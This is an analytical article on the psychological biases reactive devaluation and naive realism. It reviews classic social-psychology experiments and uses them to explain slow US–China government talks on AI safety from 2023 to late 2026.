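# Reactive devaluation and naive realism as obstacles to US–China agreements on AI safety

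## The two biases and the current state of US–China talks on AI

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to value a proposal less because a rival offered it. Naive realism is the belief that one sees a dispute objectively, and that people who disagree are therefore uninformed, irrational or biased. (In philosophy, the same term refers to a theory of perception.) Both terms come from social psychology, particularly the work of Lee Ross of Stanford University, who studied why parties in conflict turn down agreements that would benefit both sides.

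The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have held occasional government talks on the dangers of AI since 2023, with modest results. One possible reason is that officials on each side value proposals less when they come from the other side. There are other possible reasons, and this may not be the main one.

### Two tendencies in judgement

Surf Wiki's *Reactive devaluation*, an open encyclopedia entry, credits the idea to Ross and Constance Stillinger, who proposed it in 1988. Ross (1995), *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, is a chapter on the subject in a volume on barriers to settling conflicts. Some definitions are looser. The glossary entry *Reactive Devaluation*, for instance, describes a tendency to disparage another party's proposals, especially an antagonist's, which would include a low opinion of a proposal that really is bad. The stricter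 definition, which holds the proposal's content constant, is more useful because it separates reactions to the author from reactions to the text.

Researchers test for reactive devaluation with an attribution experiment, in which they show people the same proposal but randomly vary whom they name as its author. Stillinger and colleagues did this with a plan for nuclear arms cuts. Because the names are assigned at random, a reliable gap between the average ratings must come from the name. The gap does not by itself prove that people are making a mistake, since they may learn something true about who stands to gain from knowing that a rival made the proposal.

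Naive realism concerns a person's view of their own judgement, and of everybody else's. Ross and Andrew Ward (1996), in *Naive Realism in Everyday Life*, set it out as three tenets. In paraphrase, the naive realist believes:

1. I see things as they are, and my opinions follow from a direct and fair reading of the facts.
2. Other reasonable people will agree with me, provided they have the same information and consider it with an open mind.
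3. If someone still disagrees, then that person has seen different information, or is too lazy or irrational to draw the right conclusion from it, or has a view distorted by ideology, self-interest or some other bias.

The list omits the possibility that the facts allow more than one sound reading. Psychologists call the meaning a person gives to ambiguous terms or events "construal". Two negotiators can argue over a clause for a week without noticing that they interpret it differently, and a person who holds the three tenets will have trouble noticing this.

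An invented example shows how the two tendencies differ. Suppose a draft agreement contains one rule, which requires each government to warn the other within 72 hours of any serious incident involving an advanced AI model. Washington proposes it first, and an American official thinks it is sound. The talks stall, and some months later Beijing proposes the same rule, word for word. The official now notices that "serious" is undefined and that 72 hours is long enough to hide a good deal, and rates the rule as poor. Both flaws were in the American version. If the official's opinion fell only because the proposal now came from Beijing, this is reactive devaluation.

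Naive realism could have arisen earlier, while the rule was still Washington's, because it requires only a disagreement, not a change of author. Suppose the Chinese negotiators had asked whether "serious incident" covers a cyberattack that a person carries out with a model's help. The American official has always taken the phrase to mean a model that escapes its developer's control, and thinks that is simply what the words mean. The official would therefore see the question as confusion, or as an attempt to widen the rule for some hidden purpose, rather than as another reasonable interpretation.

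Naive realism can give the official grounds for reactive devaluation. Once the official has decided that the Chinese side has a hidden purpose, Beijing's draft looks like the work of a biased author, and the official searches it for a trick. A fixed-pie belief, the assumption that any gain for the other side is an equal loss for one's own, reduces the need to search, because Beijing's support for a rule seems enough to show that the United States would lose by it. A Chinese official could reason the same way about Washington's draft.

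Naive realism may contribute to reactive devaluation, but either can occur without the other. People can dislike a rival's offer out of hostility, without assuming that they see the issue more clearly, and a naive realist may happily accept a rival's text that matches their own views. Surf Wiki lists naive realism as one possible cause of reactive devaluation, along with loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains) and attitude polarization (the hardening of opposed opinions).

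### The official talks, 2023 to December 2026

The invented rule resembles something the two governments have discussed. Their official contacts on AI began with a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, where the two presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on it, according to Fudan University.

The two sides met for the dialogue in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both later called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, *Talks open window for cooperation*, 2024). Accounts of its agenda differ. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the meeting focused on military uses of AI, while Fudan University says the two sides discussed AI risks and global governance.

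The delegations also differed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies the American leaders as a senior director at the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings calls this a mismatch, with technical experts facing political and foreign policy officials. That description may be slightly oversimplified, since Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the Chinese science ministry and the internet regulator among several agencies that took part in a supporting role.

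At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers no other military use of AI. Writing ahead of the next expected dialogue, Asia Society called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The Geneva channel and the State Department's envoy post ended with the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, counted more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

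President Donald Trump and Xi discussed the matter again in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that they had agreed to hold talks between the two governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo's reported remarks included no date or agenda.

The first exchange took place in New York on Sunday 20 September 2026, during a round of trade talks. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met a delegation led by the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence, which reports only that it took place. Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade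 consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, because the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024. Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks, while economic officials led those in New York.

Expectations for New York had been low. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. Neither China Daily nor Global Times reported an agreed definition. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Bessent instead spent the weekend's meetings on a communication line for warnings about AI incidents.

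That item became an agreement within days. Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and at its end both governments announced the AI Dialogue (official talks on the risks and benefits of AI) and the incident channel (a direct line between the two countries for AI incidents). The announcements were nearly identical. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two English texts side by side. In the American text, the two countries "established" the dialogue, and the next exchange would come "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, they agreed on its establishment, and the next exchange would come "in November 2026".

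They also used different names. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House stated that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) use "AI" throughout.

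Even the timetable could be interpreted in more than one way. The Korea Times apparently took "the next exchange" to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi already planned for Shenzhen in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, a report for the Associated Press, described an AI-specific dialogue scheduled for that month, which sounds more like a separate session.

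Overall, Wu judged that the visit had produced no major breakthroughs. The governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the one-page Chinese statement had few details.

The incident channel also lacked detail. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. In the invented rule's terms, the two governments had agreed to a warning line without publishing a definition of "serious" or a deadline. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), dated 17 November, still found no public statement of who would staff the line or what would follow an alert.

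In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said Washington expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the AI Dialogue. The two sides would compare their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

#### What Shenzhen produced

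Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). It was their third meeting of the year.

The most specific outcome on AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters story). At one point he said the agreement covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that it covered "major" military actions and operations, which might leave out a single drone choosing a target. Either version is much broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

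The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), covers human control of AI in general but does not mention military AI. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and to make sure that AI always remains under human control. Trump names super intelligence, along with energy and farm products, as an area for closer cooperation. There is good evidence that the leaders discussed human control, and a named cabinet member has said that they agreed to apply it to military decisions. By 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

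The other reported outcome, an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, is best treated as unconfirmed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports it, but the phrase is missing from Xinhua's account and from Bessent's reported remarks. BigGo Finance also reports that the leaders agreed to keep the trade truce that expires in January, whereas according to the Reuters story they left the fate of the truce to their next meeting.

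It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI Dialogue took place. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes still listed it as due. On 23 November the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel. By 5 December there seems to have been no public report of a separate session or of the comparison of testing practices that Bessent had expected. The two governments kept to their timetable if the leaders' hour together counts as the exchange, but they probably missed it if the announcement meant a meeting of officials on AI.

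Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Meanwhile, the dispute over chips has intensified. On 16 November, three days before Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The new measures cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

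### Three explanations for slow progress

These dates and outcomes do not show why agreement has been slow, since an official might reject the same text for quite different reasons.

The official might be misjudging the 72-hour rule. On this view, reactive devaluation and naive realism distort how each government reads the other's offers, and the two countries are passing up rules that both would accept on their merits. The 72-hour rule should then be better received if a neutral third party proposed it, or if nobody knew who had proposed it.

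Or the suspicion might be reasonable. Each government knows more about its own AI systems and plans than its rival does, so an offer is evidence of what the side making it expects to gain. An American official who trusts the 72-hour rule less when it comes from Beijing may be drawing a fair inference. Hiding who proposed the rule would then make the official's judgement worse. Better evidence about Beijing's intentions would help, such as a costly signal, an act that a party with hostile aims would find too expensive or risky to imitate.

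The remaining explanation is that the two governments' interests conflict, and perception matters little. Each may prefer to keep its own incidents secret, or may doubt that it could ever check the other's reports. Washington restricts chip exports to stay ahead in AI, and Beijing wants those chips or a domestic replacement. If this explanation is right, the two sides could understand each other perfectly and still not agree, and it would matter little which side proposed a draft.

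## The view that a rival's authorship distorts judgement of a proposal

The evidence that people misjudge a rival's proposals builds on an earlier finding about how they judge a rival's actions. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked American university students to judge similar or identical actions by the United States and the Soviet Union. The students approved more of the American actions, and Oskamp called this a double standard when he published the results in 1965.

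In the early 1960s, it was easy to find similar actions by the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States had nuclear missiles in Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union, and in 1962 the Soviet Union placed its own in Cuba. An American who saw the missiles in Turkey as defensive and those in Cuba as provocative might have had a good reason, or might have been judging only by which country had placed them.

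Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, returned to the question with 320 first-year students and 50 actions that both countries had recently taken. They used factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to rise and fall together. For each country, the main cluster consisted of warlike or hostile actions, but the three smaller clusters had little in common between the two countries. The students apparently recognised hostility in either government but otherwise grouped American and Soviet actions differently. The country's name may have changed what kind of act they took each one to be, but factor analysis cannot establish this because it shows only which answers go together.

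The double standard was not unique to Americans. *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions*, a later study that reused some of Oskamp's items, reports it among French-Canadian students too.

Judgements of countries' actions are difficult to use as evidence of bias, though. A missile base abroad affects Americans differently depending on who owns the missiles, so an American who prefers an American base isn't necessarily making a mistake. Judgements of a treaty proposal are a better test, because its terms would bind both countries in the same way whoever drafted them.

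### The 1986 survey on nuclear arms cuts

Constance Stillinger, Michael Epelbaum, Dacher Keltner and Lee Ross ran that test in 1986. They stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a plan for nuclear disarmament, in which the two superpowers would immediately halve their long-range nuclear weapons and then get rid of the rest in stages over about fifteen years. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had recently proposed this plan, and the researchers counted only the answers of people who said they had not heard of his proposal.

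Researchers told some pedestrians that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, others that it came from Gorbachev, and the rest that it came from a group of unnamed policy analysts. They then compared how many people in each group thought the plan either favoured the United States or was even-handed.

| Named author | Favourable or even-handed | Difference from the analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% | +10 points |
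| Policy analysts | 80% | n/a |
| Gorbachev | 44% | −36 points |

With Gorbachev's name on the plan, 56% thought it was neither good for the United States nor even-handed, compared with 20% when it was attributed to the analysts, who serve as the neutral baseline. With Reagan's name, the figure was 10%. The penalty for the rival therefore accounts for 36 points of the 46-point gap between the two leaders.

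Attributing the plan to Gorbachev greatly reduced approval on all three measures below, but how that penalty compares with the bonus for Reagan depends on the measure. Approval was 80% when the plan was attributed to analysts. Reagan's name raised it by 10 percentage points and Gorbachev's lowered it by 36, more than three times as much. But Reagan's name could have added at most 20 points, so it produced half of the possible gain, while Gorbachev's produced 45% of the possible loss. Measured this way, the two effects are about the same size. The odds of approval were 4 to 1 for the analysts, 9 to 1 for Reagan and roughly 0.8 to 1 for Gorbachev, so the rival's name shifted the odds about fivefold and the president's a little more than twofold.

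Chance probably doesn't explain the penalty. Even with only 30 people in each group, a 36-point gap would be about three times its standard error (the typical size of a difference that chance alone produces). Chance could more easily explain the 10-point bonus, which would need around 100 people per group to be statistically significant by the usual test.

The neutral baseline may also be too high. Pedestrians who heard about "policy analysts" may well have pictured Americans in Washington. If so, they saw the analysts as partly on their own side, and a truly neutral author would have scored below 80%, which would make the penalty smaller and the bonus larger.

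The figures also measure beliefs about who would gain, not willingness to sign. Someone might think the plan slightly favoured the Soviet Union and still want it because it would remove the weapons. The survey does show that beliefs about who would gain depended heavily on who was named as the plan's author, though most people would expect them to come from reading the terms.

By 1991 the full report was under review at the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. It circulated as a manuscript, and many later readers know the survey only through short summaries. This is a weak foundation for such a frequently cited result, so the later experiments matter more.

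### Divestment at Stanford

The same group ran a second test on their own campus. In the 1980s, Stanford students were pressing the university to protest apartheid by selling its shares in companies that did business in South Africa. The university was considering compromises short of full divestment.

The researchers described two of these compromises to students. Under specific divestment, Stanford would immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African military or police. Under the deadline plan, a committee of students and trustees would watch events in South Africa, and the university would divest completely after two years if it saw too little progress. The researchers told one group that Stanford was about to adopt specific divestment, and another that it was about to adopt the deadline plan. They told a third group nothing about the university's intentions.

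They then asked which plan was the bigger concession. Among students who knew nothing of Stanford's intentions, 69% chose specific divestment. The share was 85% among students told that Stanford was about to adopt the deadline plan, and 40% among those told that it was about to adopt specific divestment. Most of this last group therefore saw the deadline plan, which Stanford was not offering, as the bigger concession.

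Each plan looked smaller once it was the one on offer. The content of the plans does not easily explain this, because a hidden flaw in specific divestment might explain the fall to 40% but could not also explain the rise to 85%.

In a further study, students evaluated possible plans before and after Stanford announced its real decision. They rated the plan Stanford chose more highly before the announcement than after it. This study is more realistic than the experiment with invented intentions, but its evidence is weaker because students could not be randomly assigned to hear the announcement, and campus debate may have changed their minds in the meantime.

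The students had chosen to study at the university and presumably did not regard its trustees as enemies, yet they still valued an offer less when it came from the trustees. From the arms survey alone, one might have expected this effect only between hostile states.

### Israeli and Palestinian peace plans

In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) studied the question among people living in a violent conflict, using peace plans from that conflict. Ross was one of the four researchers.

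In one study, Israeli Jews read a peace plan that the Israeli side had written. Some were told that it came from their own government, and others that it came from the Palestinians. Those who were told it was Palestinian rated it less favourably.

This reverses the arrangement of the arms survey, where the plan was the rival's and the false label was "Reagan". The American pedestrians arguably had some reason for distrust, since the Soviet leader had presumably written a plan that suited the Soviet Union. The Israeli participants, however, marked down terms that their own side had drafted with its own interests in mind, because of a false label. They could not have known the label was false, and their doubts may have been sensible given what they had been told, but those doubts led them away from a text that their own negotiators had been willing to propose.

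In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs read a Palestinian plan. The Jewish participants thought less of it when it was labelled Palestinian, and the Arab participants when it was labelled Israeli.

The Israeli study had two groups, which answers an objection that the arms survey leaves open. The pedestrians may have taken Gorbachev's name as evidence of the plan's general quality, for example that it was propaganda and nobody would ever carry it out. If an author's name worked like that, both groups in the Israeli study should have reacted to it in the same way. Instead, the label that put off one group was the more acceptable one to the other, so the reaction depended on the reader's relationship to the supposed author.

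#### Hawks and doves

The second study also separated Jewish hawks, who favour a hard line towards the Palestinians, from Jewish doves, who favour compromise. Israel had a dovish government at the time. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to that government, the Arab participants and the Jewish hawks each saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but the Jewish doves did not.

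Taken at face value, the first two verdicts contradict each other. The Arab participants thought the government's proposal favoured the Jews at the Arabs' expense, and the hawks thought the reverse. A proposal can disappoint both sides, but it cannot favour each at the other's expense, so at least one group was wrong about which side it favoured. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that authorship can distort judgement rather than merely inform it.

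The hawks' reaction also shows that the "rival" in reactive devaluation need not be foreign. They discounted their own government's proposal because the opposing political camp was in power. If only nationality mattered, hawks and doves would have responded alike. An agreement between two governments can therefore be discounted both by the other country and by the domestic opponents of whoever negotiated it. In *Relational Barriers*, Bland and Ross (2008) list conflict within each side first among the lessons Stanford scholars learned from peace work in Northern Ireland and the Middle East. They thought that practitioners had to win over the wider public and calm the hardliners, as well as bring moderates together.

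### How a name could lower a plan's value

The experiments show that the name attached to a plan can lower its rating, but they don't by themselves explain how. Bland and Ross point to two factors: that a concession has actually been offered, and who offered it. These may work through different processes.

#### A new reading of ambiguous terms

Knowing who wrote a text may change how a reader understands its words. The social psychologist Solomon Asch, whose work shaped Ross's ideas about construal, gave a well-known example in his textbook *Social Psychology* (1952). Students read the remark that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing". Those who thought it was by Thomas Jefferson, who did write it, took "rebellion" to mean fairly harmless political agitation. Those who thought it was by Lenin took it to mean revolution. Asch believed that the attribution had changed what the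 students were judging rather than their opinion of it.

The terms of a peace plan can often be read in different ways. If a draft calls for "adequate security arrangements", an Israeli who thinks the Israeli government wrote it may imagine Israeli patrols, and one who thinks the Palestinians wrote it may imagine those patrols leaving. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues explored how far such differences in interpretation account for the drop in a proposal's perceived value. A test of this kind has to show that the supposed author changes what people think the terms mean, and that this change explains the lower rating. If the rating falls just as far among people who read the terms in the same way, some other process is responsible.

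The arms survey cannot separate these possibilities, because the pedestrians judged only the plan as a whole. They may have pictured the Soviet Union cheating on the later stages when the plan was attributed to Gorbachev, and both countries complying when it was attributed to Reagan. The same would apply to Oskamp's students, who had to guess the purpose of each action.

#### Wanting what is withheld

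People may also value a thing less because they can have it. According to Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance, people who feel someone is limiting their choices come to want the excluded option more. A concession limits choice in this sense because, by offering one thing, the other side signals that it is holding back something else, which then becomes more attractive.

The Stanford experiment isolates this process better than the others. The university was the only party making an offer, so the author was the same whichever plan was offered. Only the plan on offer changed, and the students' ranking changed with it. Ambiguity may have played some part, because students could imagine a stricter or more lenient committee under the deadline plan. But that seems a roundabout explanation, because students would have had to interpret each plan's terms more favourably when Stanford withheld it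 and less favourably when Stanford offered it.

In *Dynamic Valuation*, Neale, Ross and Curhan looked for the effect in face-to-face bargaining. Participants played a student or a financial aid officer and exchanged proposals about the terms of a loan. The officers came to place less value on the proposals they received, as reactance theory predicts, but the students did not. Whether receiving an offer lowers its value to the recipient may therefore depend on the bargainer's role.

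The other result of the loan experiment was more consistent. Participants grew fonder of proposals they had made and those they ended up accepting. Neale and colleagues trace this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own opinions, which people can reduce by deciding that they like what they have done. Two negotiators who start out thinking two drafts equally good could therefore each come to prefer the one they propose, without devaluing the other side's. Researchers who compared only "our proposal" with "their proposal" would mistake this attachment for devaluation, which is why the neutral author in the 1986 survey is useful.

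#### The fixed-pie belief

People with a fixed-pie belief do not need to reread the terms at all, because the rival's approval is enough to condemn a proposal.

Attribution experiments are a poor way to isolate this belief, because participants who see a rival's name on a proposal learn both who wrote it and who wants it. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* describes an experiment that separates the two. Israeli Jewish participants read a news report about a concession that Israel had proposed to the Palestinians. Only the reported Palestinian reaction differed between versions. Participants thought better of the concession when the Palestinians had rejected it than when they had accepted it.

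A fixed-pie belief predicts this result. But a concession that the other side has rejected will not take effect, so people can praise it without losing anything, perhaps as proof of their own side's generosity. If the other side has accepted it, they will soon have to give something up. The experiment rules out the author's identity as an explanation, but it does not show whether people were reacting to the Palestinians' satisfaction or to the prospect of a real loss.

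Survey evidence is consistent with this. Maoz and McCauley's *Psychological correlates of support for compromise* reports a survey of a representative national sample of 550 Israeli Jewish adults about solutions that Israelis were debating in 2002. People who thought that the Palestinians could gain only at Israel's expense were more opposed to compromise. The causation behind this correlation could run in either direction, since people who already dislike compromise have a motive to believe that the other side would gain from it. The hawks' judgement that their own government's proposal was bad for Israel and good for the Palestinians fits the same belief that one side's gain is the other's loss.

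Some conflicts are close to zero-sum, and *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that believing a conflict is zero-sum is not necessarily irrational when people are unsure what a proposal is worth.

#### Why loss aversion is not enough

Loss aversion is often listed as a cause too, and it probably does make negotiations harder, since an even trade will feel like a bad one to both sides. But it cannot explain the attribution experiments on its own, because the losses are the same whoever is said to have made the proposal. An American in 1986 who hated giving up missiles would have given up just as many whether the plan was Reagan's or Gorbachev's. Loss aversion could produce the 36-point penalty only if Gorbachev's name first changed what people thought they were losing, and construal or the fixed-pie belief would have to explain that change.

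#### What each mechanism predicts for an AI rule

Which changes to a draft would help depends on the mechanism. In the invented example of the 72-hour rule, if construal caused the American official's lower opinion of Beijing's version, a detailed definition of "serious" should restore most of the rule's value in the official's eyes, because it would leave little to read differently.

Defining a rule's terms would not change a fixed-pie belief, the assumption that any gain for Beijing is a loss for Washington. An official who held this belief would accept that both sides understood the rule in the same way and still count Beijing's enthusiasm against it. News that Beijing had serious reservations might raise the official's opinion of the rule more than any redrafting could.

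If the official mainly wanted what was withheld, they would value the rule less as soon as Beijing formally offered it, even if the rule had been their own idea. They would turn to whatever Beijing had left out, perhaps inspections of its data centres, and might see a 48-hour deadline as the concession that mattered. If Beijing then offered 48 hours, the official could react the same way.

### From a lower rating to a failed agreement

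A drop in ratings matters only if it is large enough to stop the two sides from agreeing. Suppose a government would value the other side's concession at *v* if a neutral party had proposed it, and values what it would give up in return at *c*. Without any bias, it accepts the exchange when *v* is greater than *c*. If it discounts the rival's offer by a fraction *d*, it accepts only when (1 − *d*)*v* is greater than *c*, so *d* must be less than 1 − *c*/*v*.

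If *v* is 10 and *c* is 4, the government would still agree with a discount of up to 60%. If *c* is 8, any discount above 20% prevents the deal, even though the exchange would have left the government better off. Both governments have to judge the deal worthwhile, so a strong bias on one side is enough to block it. Reactive devaluation should therefore do the most damage to agreements with modest gains, and much less to those that both sides need badly. The experiments do not provide a value for *d*, because a fall from 80% to 44% in the share of people who call a plan fair does not show how much they discount its worth.

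The Stanford group developed these ideas with the Cold War much in mind. Bland and Ross recall that both superpowers spent vast sums and ran great risks in an arms race, even though mutual de-escalation would have served them better. They attribute this partly to psychology, but also to structural barriers, such as bureaucracies that punish political risk or the need for one side to make its concession first, and to strategic barriers, such as bluffing and delay.

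Bluffing makes reactive devaluation hard to observe in a real negotiation, because a diplomat who calls the other side's offer worthless may privately like it and be hoping for more. The pedestrians in 1986 were not bargaining and had nothing to gain by pretending to be disappointed, so their answers are better evidence of what they believed than a diplomat's would be. The same is true of the Israeli participants, who were judging the plans for a researcher.

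*Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, the Association for Psychological Science's report of a talk by Ross, describes reactive devaluation as the most impenetrable of the barriers that naive realism creates. This is a judgement from experience, since none of the experiments ranks the barriers. One reason to take it seriously is that reactive devaluation can reinforce itself. The side that made the offer knows how hard the concession was to make at home, and when the other side responds coolly, it may conclude that no offer would ever be good enough. Its next proposal is then likely to be smaller. The other side now has an objectively worse offer, which can seem to confirm its original suspicion.

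## The view that each side mistakes its own position for the neutral one

To call an offer one-sided, a negotiator needs some idea of where the middle is. Experiments that grew out of the work on naive realism found that people tend to treat their own view as the middle. If both sides do this, a draft exactly halfway between their positions will seem to each to favor the other, even if neither knows who wrote it.

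### News coverage that both sides found hostile

In September 1982, Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, days after Israeli troops moved into that part of the city. American television covered the massacre and Israel's share of the responsibility at length. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) used this coverage to test whether partisans on opposing sides would each see the same news as hostile to their own side.

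The participants were 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings. All watched the same 36 minutes of network news and rated it from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), where 5 meant fair. The average rating was 2.9 among the pro-Israeli students, 6.7 among the pro-Arab students and 3.8 among those with mixed or neutral feelings.

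An editor probably could not have satisfied both groups. To bring the pro-Israeli average up to 5, the coverage would have had to become 2.1 points more favourable to Israel. If the pro-Arab average had risen by the same amount, it would have reached 8.8, almost the top of the scale.

Vallone and colleagues identified two processes behind these ratings. One is that the groups had different standards of fairness. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%. A programme that put the figure at 40% would have seemed unfair to both groups, even if they had agreed about what it said.

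The other process is that the groups disagreed about what they had just watched. The pro-Arab students recalled that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while the pro-Israeli students recalled 16% and 57%. The groups still disagreed about fairness when the researchers controlled for these impressions, so both processes seem to have contributed.

The evidence that both sides misperceived the content is weaker than it first appears. The neutral students recalled 19% favourable references and 54% unfavourable ones, almost the same as the pro-Israeli students. The researchers advised against concluding from this that only the pro-Arab students had misjudged the programmes. They suspected that Americans who called themselves neutral leaned towards Israel, and the better-informed neutrals' ratings of bias fell about midway between those of the two camps. Without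 an independent count of the references, nobody can say whose memory was more accurate.

Among partisans in both camps, the students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their own side (correlations of 0.31 and 0.41). They also tended to be the most emotionally involved, which makes the two influences hard to separate, but knowledge was the better predictor. This is discouraging for diplomacy, because governments usually send negotiators who know the subject well.

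The effect seems to require strong feelings. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters. Two-thirds thought the media had been fair, but among those who saw bias, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed newspaper and magazine articles to supporters of both main candidates and found no general tendency to see the articles as hostile. Most of these participants no longer cared much about the campaign. A 2011 meta-analysis of 34 studies by Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim found a hostile media effect of moderate average size.

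Vallone and colleagues expected that mediators and arbitrators would face the same accusations of bias as journalists. If they were right, American and Chinese officials could each see an impartial technical body's definition of "serious incident" as favouring the other country.

### Overestimating the distance between the sides

People who consider their own view neutral still have to explain why others disagree. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) compared what opposing groups believed with what each assumed the other believed. Their main finding was that people tend to overestimate how far apart two sides are, which is now known as false polarisation.

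One of their two studies concerned the death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man who was hit and killed by a car in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York in 1986 while running from a group of white pursuers. The researchers gave a summary of the case to 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral Stanford students, and asked how far they believed various statements about it. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores for readings more favourable to Griffith and less favourable to his pursuers. Each student also predicted the average answers of the liberals and the conservatives.

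| | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| Predicted by liberals | 69 | 32 | 37 |
| Predicted by conservatives | 73 | 37 | 36 |
| Predicted by neutrals | 74 | 33 | 41 |

The predicted gap was about four times the real one. Most of the error was in predictions about conservatives, and conservatives made the same error about each other. Each of the three groups predicted that the average conservative would be more favourable to the pursuers than any of the 20 conservatives actually was.

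The students also used a seven-point scale to rate what had shaped these opinions. Liberals rated the influence of political ideology at 4.2 for themselves and 5.5 for conservatives, while conservatives rated it at 3.7 for themselves and 5.7 for liberals. Both groups thought their own side was more ideological than they were personally. Liberals rated their side at 5.1, and conservatives rated theirs at 5.4. People therefore treated their own individual position as neutral, not their camp's. By the same reasoning, an American official might think that ideology drives both Beijing and the hawks in Washington.

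The neutral students had no side to defend, yet they overestimated the gap between the two sides' views slightly more than the partisans did. A simple account of partisan bias does not easily explain this. Robinson and colleagues concluded that the error lies in how everyone imagines partisans, rather than in how partisans see the world. A mediator between Washington and Beijing could make the same error as easily as either government.

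Their other study, on abortion, produced a similar but less uniform result. Campus activists, 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life, rated their sympathy for women in several stories about abortion. For the less sympathetic stories, the groups' ratings differed by 2.9 points, but the pro-choice activists expected a gap of 4.4 and the pro-life activists 4.3. In a second questionnaire, however, students slightly underestimated how much the two sides disagreed about the possible benefits of restricting abortion, such as wider use of birth control. Overestimation is common, but officials can't assume that every apparent disagreement is exaggerated.

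These samples were small, and all the participants were students at one university. Some may also have described a stereotypical conservative or activist when asked for an average one. Later work makes it less likely that the result was a fluke of those samples. *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, which reports two further studies of abortion and party politics, again found that partisans exaggerated their disagreements, especially over the values most central to their own ideology. In 2015, Jacob Westfall and colleagues analyzed more than 30 years of national election surveys and found that Americans consistently overestimated the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' attitudes.

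Imagining a disagreement that doesn't exist is harmful because it can prevent the conversation that would correct the mistake. Two delegations might both want a warning within 72 hours of a serious AI incident, but each leave the idea off the agenda because it expects the other to reject it.

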